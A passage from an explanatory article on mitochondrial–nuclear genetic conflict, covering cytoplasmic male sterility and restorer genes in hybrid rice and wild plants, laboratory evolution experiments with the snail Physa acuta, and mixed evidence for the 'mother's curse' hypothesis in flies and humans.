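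| Seed parent | Pollen parent | mtDNA of offspring | Nuclear genes of offspring | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sterile line (rr) | Maintainer line (rr) | sterility type | rr | more of the sterile line |
| Maintainer line (rr) | itself | ordinary | rr | more of the maintainer line |
| Restorer line (RR) | itself | same as restorer line | RR | more of the restorer line |
| Sterile line (rr) | Restorer line (RR) | sterility type | Rr | fertile hybrid seed for farmers |

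The first cross works because the maintainer's pollen contributes nuclear genes but no mtDNA. The sterile line needs this pollen every generation to survive. In the last cross, the hybrid inherits the sterility gene from its mother and the restorer from its father. Its mitochondria still carry the sterility gene, but the restorer lets the plant make pollen and fill its grain.

Breeders found the first restorers by testing varieties they already had. *A review of rice male sterility types and their sterility mechanisms* reports that most early *indica* varieties from the Yangtze basin gave sterile offspring when crossed with wild-abortive plants, while some varieties from Indonesia and elsewhere in South-East Asia restored fertility. Breeders could use the first group as maintainers and the second as sources of restorers. Kazama and Toriyama wrote that by 2014 about 99 per cent of hybrid rice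 varieties relied on the wild-abortive type.

Depending on one type has drawbacks. Full restoration in wild-abortive rice usually takes more than one gene, which makes new restorer lines harder to breed. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2022) propose an alternative in *Fujian cytoplasmic male sterility and the fertility restorer gene OsRf19 provide a promising breeding system*, in which a single gene, *OsRf19*, restores fertility completely. Sterile lines can also regain fertility on their own. Anisimova and colleagues report that this happens in up to 1 per cent of plants in rice, maize and pearl millet, sometimes because the share of mtDNA carrying the sterility gene has changed. These plants fertilise themselves and contaminate the hybrid seed.

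If a farmer saves seed from the hybrid crop, selection makes the restorer noticeably more common within a generation or two. Rice mostly fertilises itself, and for simplicity we assume a single restorer gene. In Honglian rice, only pollen grains with R work, so half of the saved seeds are RR and half are Rr, and the share of R rises from 50 to 75 per cent in one generation. In wild-abortive rice, pollen grains with either version work, so a quarter of the saved seeds are rr and grow into male-sterile plants. If those plants set no seed, the share of R rises from 50 to 67 per cent in the next generation. With ordinary mtDNA, both kinds of pollen would work in every plant, and the share of R would stay at about 50 per cent.

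## Whether sterility genes or restorers win in wild populations

In a wild population, selection and chance determine how common a sterility gene and its restorer become, whereas breeders choose which lines of a crop carry each. The sterility gene may disappear. Both genes may spread to every plant, leaving a population of ordinary-looking hermaphrodites. Or both may persist at intermediate frequencies, so that females and hermaphrodites grow side by side. *Variation in plastid genomes in the gynodioecious species Silene vulgaris* reports that this mix occurs in about 2 per cent of flowering plant genera.

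### One turn of the cycle

Many models of this conflict predict a cycle, which Laugier (2024) describes in *Evolution expérimentale de la gynodioécie chez un animal et conflits nucléo-cytoplasmiques*. When the sterility gene and its restorer are both rare, the sterility gene spreads first because females make more seeds, and the restorer spreads once pollen is scarce.

Before long, most plants with the sterility gene also have the restorer, so they are hermaphrodites again and no longer make extra seeds. If the sterility gene harms its carriers even slightly, for example because its protein burdens other tissues, they now make fewer seeds than plants with ordinary mtDNA, and the gene declines. Most plants with the restorer then don't need it. If the restorer harms them, it declines too, and the sterility gene can spread again.

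### Why coexistence needs costs

Without these two kinds of harm, the cycle stops partway. To see why, let a hermaphrodite with ordinary mtDNA make 1 unit of seed. A female with the sterility gene makes 1 + k units, and a restored hermaphrodite with the sterility gene makes 1 − c. If a fraction u of the plants with the sterility gene lack the restorer, these plants make on average

u(1 + k) + (1 − u)(1 − c)

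units of seed. This is more than 1 when u is above c/(k + c). With k = 0.2 and c = 0.1, the sterility gene spreads as long as more than a third of its carriers are female, and declines once restorers have brought the share below a third. With c = 0, the threshold is zero. Any remaining females then give the sterility gene an advantage, and selection never reduces it.

Suppose the restorer is dominant and reduces the pollen of plants with ordinary mtDNA by a fraction t. With t = 0.05 and the same k and c, a rare restorer spreads only if more than about 6.5 per cent of plants have the sterility gene. Below that, the harm it does in the many plants with ordinary mtDNA outweighs the pollen it restores in the few with the sterility gene. With t = 0, selection never acts against the restorer, however rare the sterility gene becomes.

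The table gives the outcomes for a large, well-mixed population in which females make clearly less than twice as many seeds as hermaphrodites.

| Harm from the sterility gene in restored plants (c) | Harm from the restorer in plants with ordinary mtDNA (t) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | The restorer spreads until there are no females. The sterility gene stays at whatever share it has reached. |
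| none | some | The sterility gene spreads to every plant, and then the restorer does. |
| some | none | The restorer becomes common and the sterility gene disappears. |
| some | some | Recurring cycles or lasting coexistence are possible. |

In the second row, the restorer's harmful effect keeps it out of some plants, so there are always females to spread the sterility gene until ordinary mtDNA disappears. After that, the restorer no longer harms any plant and can spread unopposed.

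Published models broadly agree. *Silene, a versatile model system*, a review of a group of wild flowers, states that if restorers do not harm the plants that carry them, they spread to every plant and the females disappear. Dufay and colleagues predicted in 2007 that coexistence would not evolve if a restorer harmed only plants with the sterility gene (the third row of the table). In Bailey and colleagues' 2003 models, coexistence was possible under the widest range of conditions when restorers harmed plants with either kind of mtDNA. Females were most common when a single copy of the restorer was enough to cause the harm.

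The cycles can continue indefinitely in the model of Gouyon and colleagues (1991), but in several other models the swings gradually shrink and the population settles at a stable mixture. The size of the swings depends on the seed advantage of females and on how much restorer genes reduce the fitness of plants that carry them.

The cycle can also end if females' seed advantage is much larger than the harm from the sterility gene. The gene then spreads to every plant while the restorer stays at an intermediate frequency, so whether a plant is female depends only on its nuclear genes. In simple cases, this requires females to make more than twice as many seeds as restored hermaphrodites, which is the usual threshold for nuclear male sterility.

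In some populations of ribwort plantain (*Plantago lanceolata*), every kind of mtDNA seems to cause sterility unless the plant has the matching restorer. Suppose there are two kinds, A and B, and the restorer for A has become common. Few plants with A are now female, while many plants with B are, so B spreads at the expense of A. A can therefore decline even if it doesn't itself harm the plant. If restorers make the plants that carry them less fit, that is enough to keep both kinds of mtDNA in the population.

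### Small and scattered populations

Plants often grow in small patches that die out and start again from a few seeds. Couvet and colleagues (1998) modelled two sterility genes, each with its own dominant restorer, in patches with little gene flow between them. Both sterility genes persisted across the set of patches even though the restorers did not reduce the plants' fitness. A patch often lost one of the sterility genes or its restorer, but seeds from elsewhere could bring in a sterility gene, which spread again if the patch lacked the matching restorer.

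Chance can also have the opposite effect. Dufay and Pannell showed in 2010 that small populations can lose their females even when selection alone would keep them. Because pollen rarely carries mtDNA, pollen from other patches didn't prevent a patch from losing its mtDNA variety, but it helped maintain the polymorphism across the patches as a whole. Fitness penalties are therefore necessary for coexistence in a large, well-mixed population but not in every landscape.

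Pollen occasionally transmits mitochondria, and this leakage could also matter. *Silene, a versatile model system* describes a model in which leakage helps several kinds of mtDNA persist. McCauley and Olson expect it to affect how long sterility genes and restorers coexist.

### Females and restorer costs in wild plants

The share of females differs greatly between populations of the same species in ribwort plantain, sea beet (*Beta vulgaris* subspecies *maritima*), wild radish and several other plants. Gouyon and colleagues suggested that these populations were at different points in the cycle. They may be, but the share would also vary by chance among patches that start from a few seeds. A low share of females could mean either that the sterility gene is rare or that restorers are common. In wild radish, the frequency of the restorer ranges from 41 to 100 per cent between populations. If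 the restorer is a single dominant gene and plants mate at random, about 35 per cent of plants with the sterility gene would be female at a frequency of 41 per cent, and none at 100 per cent.

DNA provides evidence over longer periods. In *Silene*, mitochondrial genes vary more in species that have both females and hermaphrodites than in related species that don't. This pattern fits long coexistence better than regular takeovers of whole populations by new sterility genes, because each takeover would remove most of the variation. But a higher mutation rate in the more variable species could produce the same pattern.

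Sea beet is the best of these plants for testing whether restorers harm the plants that carry them. Two studies, from 2008 and 2011, found signs that restorers reduce male function in plants with ordinary mtDNA. Sterility-causing mtDNA and ordinary mtDNA can coexist stably only if restorers do this harm. The species also has several sterility types. Kubota, Oishi and colleagues (2024), in *Mitochondrial phylogeny and distribution of cytoplasmic male sterility-associated genes in Beta vulgaris*, compared mtDNA from 600 wild and cultivated samples to work out how these types are related.

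De Haan and colleagues found in 1997 that restorers reduced female function in ribwort plantain, and an earlier study suggested that the sterility mtDNA did too. A 2003 study suggested that sterility mtDNA also reduced female function in *Silene vulgaris*, based on the number and weight of seeds. But in the mtDNA studies, researchers had no genetic marker to distinguish restored hermaphrodites from ordinary ones, so they may have assigned some plants to the wrong group.

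It is less clear whether the fitness losses from restoration are large enough. *Widespread male sterility and trioecy in androdioecious Mercurialis annua* inferred the loss from the sex ratios of wild populations of annual mercury, a weed. Hermaphrodites make up 60 to 100 per cent of a population, and males and females each make up 0 to 40 per cent. Simulations matched these figures only with a fitness loss between 0.15 and 0.4, combined with certain rates of selfing and inbreeding depression. The loss wasn't measured directly, so the estimate is only as reliable as the model.

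Few studies have directly measured the cost of restorer genes. Most cover only one or two populations of a species, and the cost may depend on the environment. In the great blue lobelia (*Lobelia siphilitica*), where restorers reduce pollen quality, Caruso and Case found in 2013 that the share of females varied with the cost of restoration across populations. This pattern supports the models better than either measurement alone, but the study compared populations at one time and did not track how they changed.

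Populations without females are even harder to interpret. *A Cryptic Cytoplasmic Male Sterility Unveils a Possible Gynodioecious Past* reports hidden male sterility in *Arabidopsis thaliana*, in which all plants normally look like hermaphrodites. A survey of flowers therefore can't distinguish a conflict that has ended from one that never happened. The ideal test would follow both the sterility and restorer genes over many generations, which is slow in most plants.

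### A snail with two very different kinds of mtDNA

The freshwater snail *Physa acuta* makes such a test practical. It is about a centimetre long, breeds easily in the laboratory and has a generation time of about two months. Each snail is a hermaphrodite. When two mate, one acts as the male and the other as the female, but a snail that finds no partner can fertilise its own eggs.

*Cytoplasmic Male Sterility in Physa!* (Dillon 2022) describes how the discovery began. Emilien Luquet of the University of Lyon was sequencing a standard mitochondrial gene in snails from a backwater of the Rhône, and a few sequences looked like those of another species. His team bred 34 family lines from the site. Five had the strange mtDNA, which differed from the normal type by a median of 44.4 per cent across the whole mitochondrial genome. But the nuclear genes showed no such split, so the snails belonged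 to a single interbreeding population.

David and colleagues (2022), in *Extreme mitochondrial DNA divergence underlies genetic conflict over sex determination*, compared this difference with the one between snail groups that separated 475 million years ago. They attributed the difference to a higher mutation rate, because both changes that alter proteins and changes that don't had become more frequent. They called the strange type D, for divergent, and the normal type N.

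To test whether a snail could father offspring, researchers paired it with an albino. Albinism is recessive, so any pigmented young the albino produced must have been fathered by its pigmented partner. D snails rarely mated as males, made very little sperm and fathered almost no young. They still laid eggs normally, so they were effectively female. This was the first case of cytoplasmic male sterility in an animal.

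The first study did not confirm two parts of the pattern seen in plants. Dillon mentions some evidence that D snails laid more eggs than normal ones, but Laugier reports that the study found no difference in female fertility. The study also found no sign of restorers. About 8 per cent of D snails were fertile as males, but this could mean that the sterility is sometimes incomplete.

### A second sterility type and its restorers

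When Laugier and her colleagues tested more snails around Lyon, they found a third type of mtDNA, which they called K. It made up 12 per cent of the sample at one site and 32 per cent at another, but was absent at two others. In the standard gene, K differed from N by about 23 per cent and from D by about 28 per cent, so it isn't a recent offshoot of D.

Wild K snails mostly behaved like normal hermaphrodites. To test whether nuclear genes were hiding male sterility, the researchers gradually replaced those genes while keeping the mtDNA. They started with 12 family lines of K snails and 13 of N snails. In every generation, they mated mothers from these lines with albino fathers from a laboratory stock and continued each line with the pigmented daughters. The daughters kept their mother's mtDNA but received half their nuclear genes from the albino stock, which had carried only N mtDNA for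 more than 80 generations.

| Generation | Expected share of nuclear genes from Lyon | K snails able to father young |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 22 of 27 |
| 5 | about 6% | 8 of 26 |
| 11 to 17 | 0.1% or less | about 40% |

N snails remained fertile throughout, so the albino stock's nuclear genes didn't cause sterility by themselves. The best explanation is that K causes male sterility and that snails around Lyon have nuclear genes that restore fertility. The decline in K males also rules out K being an unusual but harmless type.

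If a single dominant restorer were responsible, its estimated frequency in the wild K snails would be 56 per cent. The share of snails without a copy would be 0.44², or 19 per cent, which matches the 5 of 27 that failed to father young in the first generation. But the same method gives a frequency of 26 per cent in the albino stock, which is surprising because a restorer that reduces fitness should have become rare after 80 generations without K.

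In *Complex genetic determinism of male-fertility restoration in the gynodioecious snail Physa acuta*, Skarlou, Laugier and colleagues (2025) found that male fertility in snails with sterility-causing mtDNA was heritable in both populations but had a different genetic basis in each. In the albino stock, individual nuclear variants seemed to have small effects on whether sterility appeared. In the population that had lived with this mtDNA, they found signs of strong, dominant restorers. The 26 per cent is therefore probably not the frequency of any one gene. Selection may have made strong restorers common where they were useful, while the weak variants in the albino stock may have helped only by accident.

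The K type also seems to have spread recently. Samples from Singapore and South Africa had almost the same sequence as those from Lyon, while North American samples differed by about 7 per cent. People have carried this snail from North America to most of the world, so a few K founders could explain the similarity. But the species as a whole lost little genetic diversity as it spread, which makes it more likely that selection also helped K spread.

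### Eleven generations in the laboratory

Laugier and her colleagues had both K and its restorers, so they could directly test the prediction that K should decline when restorers are common, which is one part of the cycle.

They mated N snails with K snails and took young from both parents. These young had N or K mtDNA, depending on the mother, but the same mixture of nuclear genes. They used the young to start populations in which 5, 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the snails had K mtDNA. Each population had 150 adults per generation. They usually identified the mtDNA of 50 of these adults, every generation at first and then every second generation. Bacterial infections and accidents ended some populations early.

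K declined in most of the populations and disappeared from seven. In her thesis, Laugier estimated that K snails had 18 per cent lower fitness than N snails (95 per cent confidence interval 9 to 27 per cent). Leaving out one unusual population raised the estimate to 21 per cent. The published version, *Cytoplasmic Male Sterility Declines in the Presence of Resistant Nuclear Backgrounds* (2025), gives about 20 per cent, and *The War Within*, Cameron's summary for the American Society of Naturalists, gives roughly 21. A 20 per cent disadvantage is large enough to reduce a type from 50 per cent of a population to about 10 per cent in ten generations.

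In the unusual population, K rose from 50 to 98 per cent between the sixth and seventh generations and stayed there. Chance strongly affected this experiment, making the shares fluctuate as much as they would in an ideal population of only about 22 snails, probably because many of the 150 adults left no young. But a typical random change from 50 per cent in a population of that size would be about 11 percentage points, so a jump of 48 points is hard to attribute to ordinary chance. Laugier found nothing else unusual about these snails. They don't undermine the main result, because the estimate changes little without them.

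In the sixth generation, about 88 per cent of the tested snails were fertile as males, with no significant difference between K and N snails. So K was declining even though its carriers could still father young. How K harmed them remains unclear. K and N snails had similar body weights and laid similar numbers of eggs when researchers raised them alone. In a separate test, 83 per cent of eggs from K mothers survived to become young snails, compared with 88 per cent from N mothers. This difference is real but far too small to explain a 20 per cent disadvantage. The rest of the disadvantage may appear only when snails compete for food and mates in a crowded tank, or it may come from traits the researchers didn't measure.

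The experiment is good evidence that a sterility type can decline quickly when restorers are common, but it doesn't show the rest of the cycle. Restorers stayed common while K declined, so any harm they do to snails with N mtDNA was too small to make restorers much rarer in that time. If they do no such harm, the simple model predicts that K will disappear and restorers will remain, not that both will keep cycling.

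### Energy and temperature

Differences in respiration may explain the male sterility. Bererd, Roussel and colleagues compared the three types of snail in *Cytoplasmic male sterility and mitochondrial metabolism* (2026). Complex I, the first large enzyme of the respiratory chain, includes proteins from both genomes. It contributed less to respiration in male-sterile D snails, and complex II, whose parts all come from nuclear genes, partly compensated. Restored K snails had normal respiration through complex I, but more protons leaked back across the inner mitochondrial membrane without helping to make ATP. They also relied more on metabolism that doesn't use oxygen. This waste of energy could explain why K snails grow more slowly.

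These findings resemble the energy explanation for sterility in plants. But D differs from N throughout its mitochondrial genome, so weak complex I could be a side effect of the high mutation rate rather than the cause of sterility. Bererd and colleagues propose that oxidative stress or slow ATP production might link weak complex I to sterility, but they leave the question open. Their preprint, *Can't be male without complex I*, stated that sterility "is associated with" altered complex I, whereas the journal version says only that it might be.

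Another preprint, *Temperature-dependant benefits and costs of cytoplasmic male sterility in snail Physa acuta*, compared the three types at two temperatures. It reports that the sterility mtDNA improved female fitness when restorers were absent and reduced it when they were present. In models, the sterility gene needs both effects to spread while restorers are rare and decline once restorers are common. Differences in body mass explained the benefits and costs, which were greater in the cold. Temperature did not affect whether the snails were male-sterile.

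The egg test fits this result. At 20°C, developed eggs from K mothers hatched slightly less often than those from N mothers, while at 25°C there was no significant difference. Laugier's populations lived at about 25°C, so K's disadvantage might be greater in colder water. If so, the balance between sterility types and restorers could differ between a cool river and a warm pond, and K's disadvantage measured at one temperature would not reliably predict its disadvantage at the other.

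### Whether other animals have it

The snail shows that this conflict doesn't require the large, repetitive mtDNA of plants. The mitochondrial genomes of N, D and K are about the same length and contain the same genes, although the gene order differs. Biologists had suspected that animal mtDNA had too little spare DNA to be rearranged into sterility genes. Researchers haven't found which mutation causes sterility in D or K, so they don't know whether the mechanism resembles any plant's.

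The researchers also don't know why both sterility types, D and K, have changed so much. A high mutation rate could have caused the sterility, or helped it persist by producing changes that restorers didn't match. Laugier also considers a common cause, such as a bacterium that passes from mother to offspring, but has no evidence for one. Until this is clear, D and K are weak evidence that mitochondrial sterility arises easily in animals, because both occur in the same species and may have a cause specific to it.

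About a third of animal species other than insects are hermaphrodites, so there could be many undiscovered cases of male sterility. It is easy to see in a flower without pollen, but a snail's reproductive organs are inside its body. Researchers may also have discarded useful evidence. Dillon writes that his colleague Amy Wethington found four *Physa acuta* in South Carolina about twenty years ago with mtDNA about 30 per cent different from the others'. Journal reviewers suspected a laboratory error or an unrecognised species, and she left the sequences out of her dissertation.

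Other snail species, including the land snail *Cepaea nemoralis* and a freshwater limpet, also have very different kinds of mtDNA. Dillon suspects that these are more cases of male sterility, but nobody can tell without testing whether the animals father young. In *Leptoxis*, a freshwater snail with separate sexes, researchers found no connection between sex and mtDNA type. *No evidence for strong cytonuclear conflict over sex allocation* reports a search for such conflict in a hermaphroditic flatworm, which also found no evidence of it. Charbonnier, who is studying the conflict for a doctoral thesis, calls *Physa acuta* the only known animal example.

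In most animals, males and females are separate individuals, so stopping a male from making sperm doesn't lead to more eggs. A sterility gene in these species therefore lacks the advantage that can spread it through a population of hermaphroditic snails, and we can't infer from *Physa acuta* how often mitochondrial genes harm males in species with separate sexes.

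## Mother's curse: mitochondrial mutations that harm males

In animals with separate sexes, a mitochondrial mutation that harms males can become common even if it brings females no benefit. Biologists call the spread or persistence of such mutations mother's curse. The theory is simple, but tests in flies, beetles, copepods, birds and mammals have given mixed results.

### The weak form and the strong form

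Edmands (2024) reviewed most of this research in *Mother's Curse effects on lifespan and aging* and distinguished two forms of the idea. In the weak form, a mutation harms males and has little or no effect on females. In the strong form, it harms males and benefits females.

Suppose an mtDNA mutation reduces the number of offspring males have by 10 per cent and has no effect on females. Selection on mtDNA doesn't act on effects in males, so the mutation becomes more or less common by chance. It does reduce the transmission of nuclear genes, because half of their copies pass through males, so selection favours any nuclear change that undoes the harm. But selection on mtDNA doesn't oppose that change, so the weak form isn't conflict in the strict sense that Havird and colleagues use.

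A mutation that also gives females 6 per cent more offspring does put the two genomes in conflict, because selection favours it in the mtDNA but would remove it from an autosome. If females gained 10 per cent and males lost 6, selection would favour the mutation in either genome, but would still favour nuclear changes that helped the males.

Nuclear genes may also be able to resolve this conflict in a way they can't in hermaphroditic plants. When a restorer gene brings back pollen in a hermaphrodite, the plant usually loses the extra seeds that made the sterility gene spread. In a species with separate sexes, a nuclear gene that acts only in males could undo the harm without reducing the benefit to females, so the mtDNA would lose nothing. The conflict lasts only if the harm and the benefit are too closely linked for nuclear genes to change one without the other.

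One partner can therefore harm the other even when their interests aren't opposed. A weak-form mutation gains nothing from harming males, and it persists because the harm doesn't reduce its transmission.

### Where the idea came from

Steven Frank and Laurence Hurst set out the weak form in a one-page article, *Mitochondria and male disease* (1996). They called the difference between the sexes "previously unnoted", although 15 years earlier Cosmides and Tooby had discussed mitochondrial genes that make males prone to disease. Frank and Hurst added an estimate of how common such a mutation could become.

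Let μ be the rate at which the mutation arises in the female germline and s the fraction of offspring that a female loses by carrying it. If a share q of the population has the mutation, each generation adds about μ to that share and selection removes about sq. The two balance when

q = μ/s.

This formula doesn't include the loss to males. In Frank and Hurst's example, the mutation arises once in 10,000 transmissions and reduces fertility by 1 per cent in females and 50 per cent in males. It settles at a frequency of 1 per cent in the population. If fathers passed on mtDNA as often as mothers, the average loss would be 25.5 per cent instead of 1, and the mutation would settle at about 0.04 per cent. Maternal inheritance makes it roughly 25 times as common. Selection still acts against it in both genomes, but much more weakly in the mtDNA.

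Frank and Hurst expected to find such mutations in sperm. A sperm's mitochondria are packed tightly at the base of its tail, and almost all the energy they produce goes into swimming, so any loss of power probably slows the sperm. Most other tissues work reasonably well until they have lost 80 or 90 per cent of their mitochondrial capacity. A mutation could therefore damage sperm without noticeably harming females.

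Frank and Hurst also pointed to Leber's hereditary optic neuropathy, a form of blindness caused by mutations in mtDNA. About 85 per cent of the people affected are male. An earlier study had suggested that a second mutation on the X chromosome explained this, but several later studies failed to support it. Frank and Hurst thought their logic was beyond dispute, but they couldn't say how often mutations arise that harm males much more than females.

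Gemmell, Metcalf and Allendorf named the idea "mother's curse" in a 2004 paper on how mtDNA affects individual fitness and the survival of populations. Population survival is a concern because selection on mtDNA does not stop a mutation from spreading when it harms only male fertility.

### Fruit flies with exchanged mtDNA

To test the idea, researchers compare animals that have different mtDNA but the same nuclear genes. They can breed such flies through repeated crosses, as Laugier and her colleagues did with snails, or more quickly with special chromosomes that suppress genetic reshuffling.

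The mother's curse hypothesis predicts that exchanging mtDNA between populations will change males more than females. In every population, selection has removed most mitochondrial mutations that harm females, but mutations that harm only males have accumulated, and these differ from one population to another.

In *Experimental evidence supports a sex-specific selective sieve in mitochondrial genome evolution*, Innocenti, Morrow and Dowling (2011) combined five types of fruit fly mtDNA with the same nuclear genome and measured the activity of nuclear genes. The mtDNA came from flies in five countries, according to Medical Xpress (2011). Changing the mtDNA altered the activity of 7 genes in females and 1,172 in males, about 300 of them active mainly in the testes or the glands that contribute to semen. But Edmands points out that a change in gene activity needn't alter the amount of protein,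 let alone the number of offspring.

In 2012, Camus and colleagues combined 13 types of mtDNA with a single nuclear genome and recorded how long the flies lived, a trait closer to fitness. The type of mtDNA affected how fast males aged and when they died, but had no significant effect on how long females lived.

Both experiments used only one nuclear genome, so the sex difference could have been specific to that genome. To address this, Carnegie, Reuter and colleagues (2021), in *Mother's curse is pervasive across a large mitonuclear Drosophila panel*, combined nine nuclear genomes with nine types of mtDNA. One of the 81 combinations wasn't viable. They measured the wings of 15 males and 15 females from each of the other 80, because wing size closely tracks body size and growth depends heavily on mitochondria.

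| Source of variation in wing size | Males | Females |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear genome | 49% | 51% |
| mtDNA | 2.3% | 0.9% |
| Particular combinations of the two | 15.6% | 10.8% |

The mtDNA produced more variation in males than in females on eight of the nine nuclear genomes. If neither sex were more affected, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4 per cent of the time. If one of those eight genomes had gone the other way, the figure would be about 18 per cent. The nine comparisons also aren't fully independent, because they use the same nine types of mtDNA. The finding does more to address the objection about using one nuclear genome than to establish the size of the sex difference.

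It also gives no support to the strong form, under which what helps one sex should tend to harm the other. Combinations that made males larger usually made females larger too, with a correlation of 0.83 between the sexes. But wing size is an imperfect guide here, since larger males aren't clearly fitter, as Carnegie and colleagues note.

Evidence for the strong form comes mainly from other fly experiments. In 2018, Camus and Dowling found that types of mtDNA that gave females high reproductive success tended to give males low success. In 2020, Nagarajan-Radha and colleagues reported a similar opposition between the sexes for metabolic rate. Edmands still describes the evidence for such mutations in animals as somewhat limited.

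### Two mutations that lower male fertility

Comparisons of whole mitochondrial genomes can't identify the mutation responsible. In two cases, researchers have come close.

*A mitochondrial DNA hypomorph of cytochrome oxidase specifically impairs male fertility* (Patel, Miriyala and colleagues, 2016) described flies with one changed amino acid in COX2, a part of cytochrome c oxidase that mtDNA encodes. The change weakened the enzyme and reduced male fertility. Edmands reports that some nuclear backgrounds from the same species restored the males' fertility completely, as expected if nuclear genes can compensate for the mutation.

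Reviewers raised two problems with the first version of Patel and colleagues' paper. The team claimed to have isolated the mutation through a new method of experimental evolution, but the parental stock already carried it. And the males lost fertility only at high temperatures, which makes it harder to say how much the mutation would matter in the wild.

A more recent experiment casts doubt on whether the mutation spares females. In *Mitochondrial genetic effects mediate the response to stress through development*, Chakraborty, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) compared females carrying this COX2 mutation with females that had the same nuclear genome and its usual mtDNA. They put three females and three standard males in each vial, with 35 to 40 vials per group, and counted the offspring. On ordinary food, females with the mutation had significantly fewer offspring. Changing the larval food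 could increase the number of offspring they had, in one case by about 77 per cent.

Chakraborty and colleagues didn't measure male fertility, so males may still suffer more. But in flies with that nuclear genome and diet, selection would act against the mutation in females too. Whether a mutation counts as mother's curse can therefore depend on diet. The same flies had a normal resting metabolic rate as adults, so measuring metabolism alone would have missed the effect.

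The other mutation is in cytochrome b, part of complex III. In 2011, Clancy and colleagues linked it to male sterility in flies with a standard laboratory nuclear genome, but males with other nuclear genomes were more fertile. In later work by Camus and Dowling, females with this mtDNA seemed to reproduce unusually well, which makes the mutation a leading candidate for the strong form of mother's curse in an animal with separate sexes. It remains only a candidate because the comparison involved few types of mtDNA and was made under laboratory conditions.

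### Leber's neuropathy in French Canadians

In 2017, Milot and colleagues studied mother's curse in people by following a mutation for Leber's neuropathy through about 290 years of French Canadian genealogies. Many French Canadians with the mutation descend through the female line from one woman who settled in New France in the 1660s. Researchers can use church and civil records to trace who inherited her mtDNA, when they died and how many children they had.

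Men with the mutation left fewer descendants than other men, mostly because more of them died as infants. Women with it did not have the same disadvantage. The researchers estimated that if men passed on mtDNA, selection would have reduced the mutation's frequency by roughly a third per generation. Because women pass it on instead, they predicted no significant change.

This is the best evidence that male harm can persist in a natural population, because it measures survival and reproduction over many generations. But it comes from one maternal lineage, whose members share all their mtDNA, so another mutation in that mtDNA could contribute to the harm. The infant deaths are also puzzling, because the blindness usually begins in early adulthood. And because women in the lineage showed no measurable benefit or harm, the case fits the weak form of mother's curse and doesn't show that selection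 acted in opposite directions on the two genomes.

Other human evidence is less clear. An early study linked types of mtDNA to how well men's sperm swim, but two later studies found no link. Edmands adds that a trait found only in males is a poor test, because nobody can check whether the same mtDNA has a smaller effect in females.

### Results that don't fit

Edmands lists, as examples, 25 animal studies that support mother's curse and 11 that don't. These numbers can't settle the question, partly because journals may be more likely to publish positive results. More than half of the supporting studies are on fruit flies, as are seven of the other 11.

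Some of the contrary studies cover the same traits as the supporting ones. In 2016, Mossman and colleagues measured gene activity in flies, as Innocenti and colleagues had, but didn't find the same bias towards males. Mossman's team used fewer types of mtDNA, some of them from a different fly species. Mitochondria from another species might have unusual effects that hide the ordinary pattern. This explanation isn't fully convincing, though, because Edmands cites work on the same flies in which mtDNA differences within a species mattered more than those between species.

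*Temperature-Sensitive Reproduction and the Physiological and Evolutionary Potential for Mother’s Curse* (Montooth, Dhawanjewar and Meiklejohn, 2019) examines a mismatch between a mitochondrial transfer RNA and its nuclear-encoded enzyme. The mismatch generally harmed females more than males. It reduced male fertility only when the males had developed at high temperatures, and a change of diet partly reversed the damage. Sperm production may need so much energy that a small defect matters only when heat raises the demand further.

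Recent work on a different fly found little sign of the curse among types of mtDNA that occur in the same populations. *Drosophila subobscura* has two main types, about equally common over most of its range. In *Mechanisms Maintaining Mitochondrial DNA Polymorphisms*, Erić, Savić Veselinović and colleagues (2025) swapped nuclear genomes within 11 pairs of lines from eastern Serbia over at least 14 generations. Each pair gave four combinations of mtDNA and nuclear genome, for a total of 44 lines. The researchers tested how long about 3,000 flies survived without food or water and followed more than 50,000 eggs.

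Females survived dry conditions about 14 per cent longer than males with either type of mtDNA. The effect of mtDNA type on survival differed between the sexes in only one of the 11 groups, which could easily be chance. mtDNA type affected the proportion of males among the adults in two groups, but not overall, and had no detectable effect on development time in any group. The two types differ at few known sites, so they may lack male-harming mutations. Comparing them is a weaker test than exchanging mtDNA between distant populations, but it uses variation closer to what selection acts on in nature.

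The effects of mitochondria can also be hard to separate from those of other things that mothers pass on. Dowling and Wolff (2023), in *Evolutionary genetics of the mitochondrial genome*, describe a study that exchanged cytoplasm among three fly populations and recorded lifespan. Across all three, the exchange didn't clearly affect males more than females. One population carried *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that lives inside cells and also passes through the egg, which made it difficult to isolate the effect of mtDNA. Within that population, one type of mtDNA was associated with longer life than another, and the difference was larger in males.

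Comparisons across species have given the mother's curse hypothesis no more support. In 2023, Cayuela and colleagues found no difference between the sexes in how accumulated mtDNA mutations affected lifespan or ageing across 108 mammal species. In 2014, Dobler and colleagues combined data on body measurements, life history and metabolism from 14 animal species and found that genes in the cytoplasm tended to have larger effects in females, the opposite of the prediction. Edmands warns that such surveys have limited power to detect an effect. The results don't rule out the curse in particular species, but they count against a large effect in most species.

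### Sex chromosomes as another explanation

Mother's curse could explain why females outlive males in most mammals, but so could other factors. A harmful mutation on a male's single X chromosome has its full effect, while a female's second X often masks it. Competition for mates may also shorten male lives, if males sacrifice survival for reproduction.

Birds and butterflies help separate these explanations. In both groups, females have the unmatched pair of sex chromosomes and males tend to live longer. Mothers pass on the mitochondria in these animals too, so if mother's curse alone explained the difference in lifespan, males would die younger. The pattern fits the sex-chromosome explanation better. Mother's curse might still shorten male lives in these animals, but not by enough to reverse the difference.

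Males may also vary more than females because of their sex chromosomes rather than their mitochondria, which can complicate experiments. Carnegie and colleagues checked for this by comparing flies with their original combinations of mtDNA and nuclear genes, and found that wing size varied about equally in the two sexes. With only nine such lines, they could have missed a modest difference. But the problem is less serious in highly inbred lines than in wild flies, because inbred females have two nearly identical X chromosomes, so recessive mutations on the X show up in them as well as in males.

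The copepod *Tigriopus californicus*, a small marine crustacean, is the only animal on Edmands's list of supporting cases that has no sex chromosomes. This makes it the best suited to ruling out sex chromosomes as the cause of differences between males and females, but the results are mixed. In one study, its mitochondria affected gene activity in the way mother's curse predicts. In another, which measured fertility and lifespan, mismatched genomes harmed females more, especially in crosses between the most distant populations.

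The question matters in practice for mitochondrial replacement, a form of IVF that combines the parents' nuclear DNA with a donor's healthy mtDNA. American advisers recommended starting with male embryos, because men wouldn't pass the donor's mtDNA to their children. But if mother's curse were common in people, male embryos would be most at risk from a poor match between the donor's mtDNA and the parents' nuclear genes. Edmands raises this concern but advises caution about expecting mtDNA to harm males in medical settings, because the evidence is uneven.

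### When females mate with their brothers

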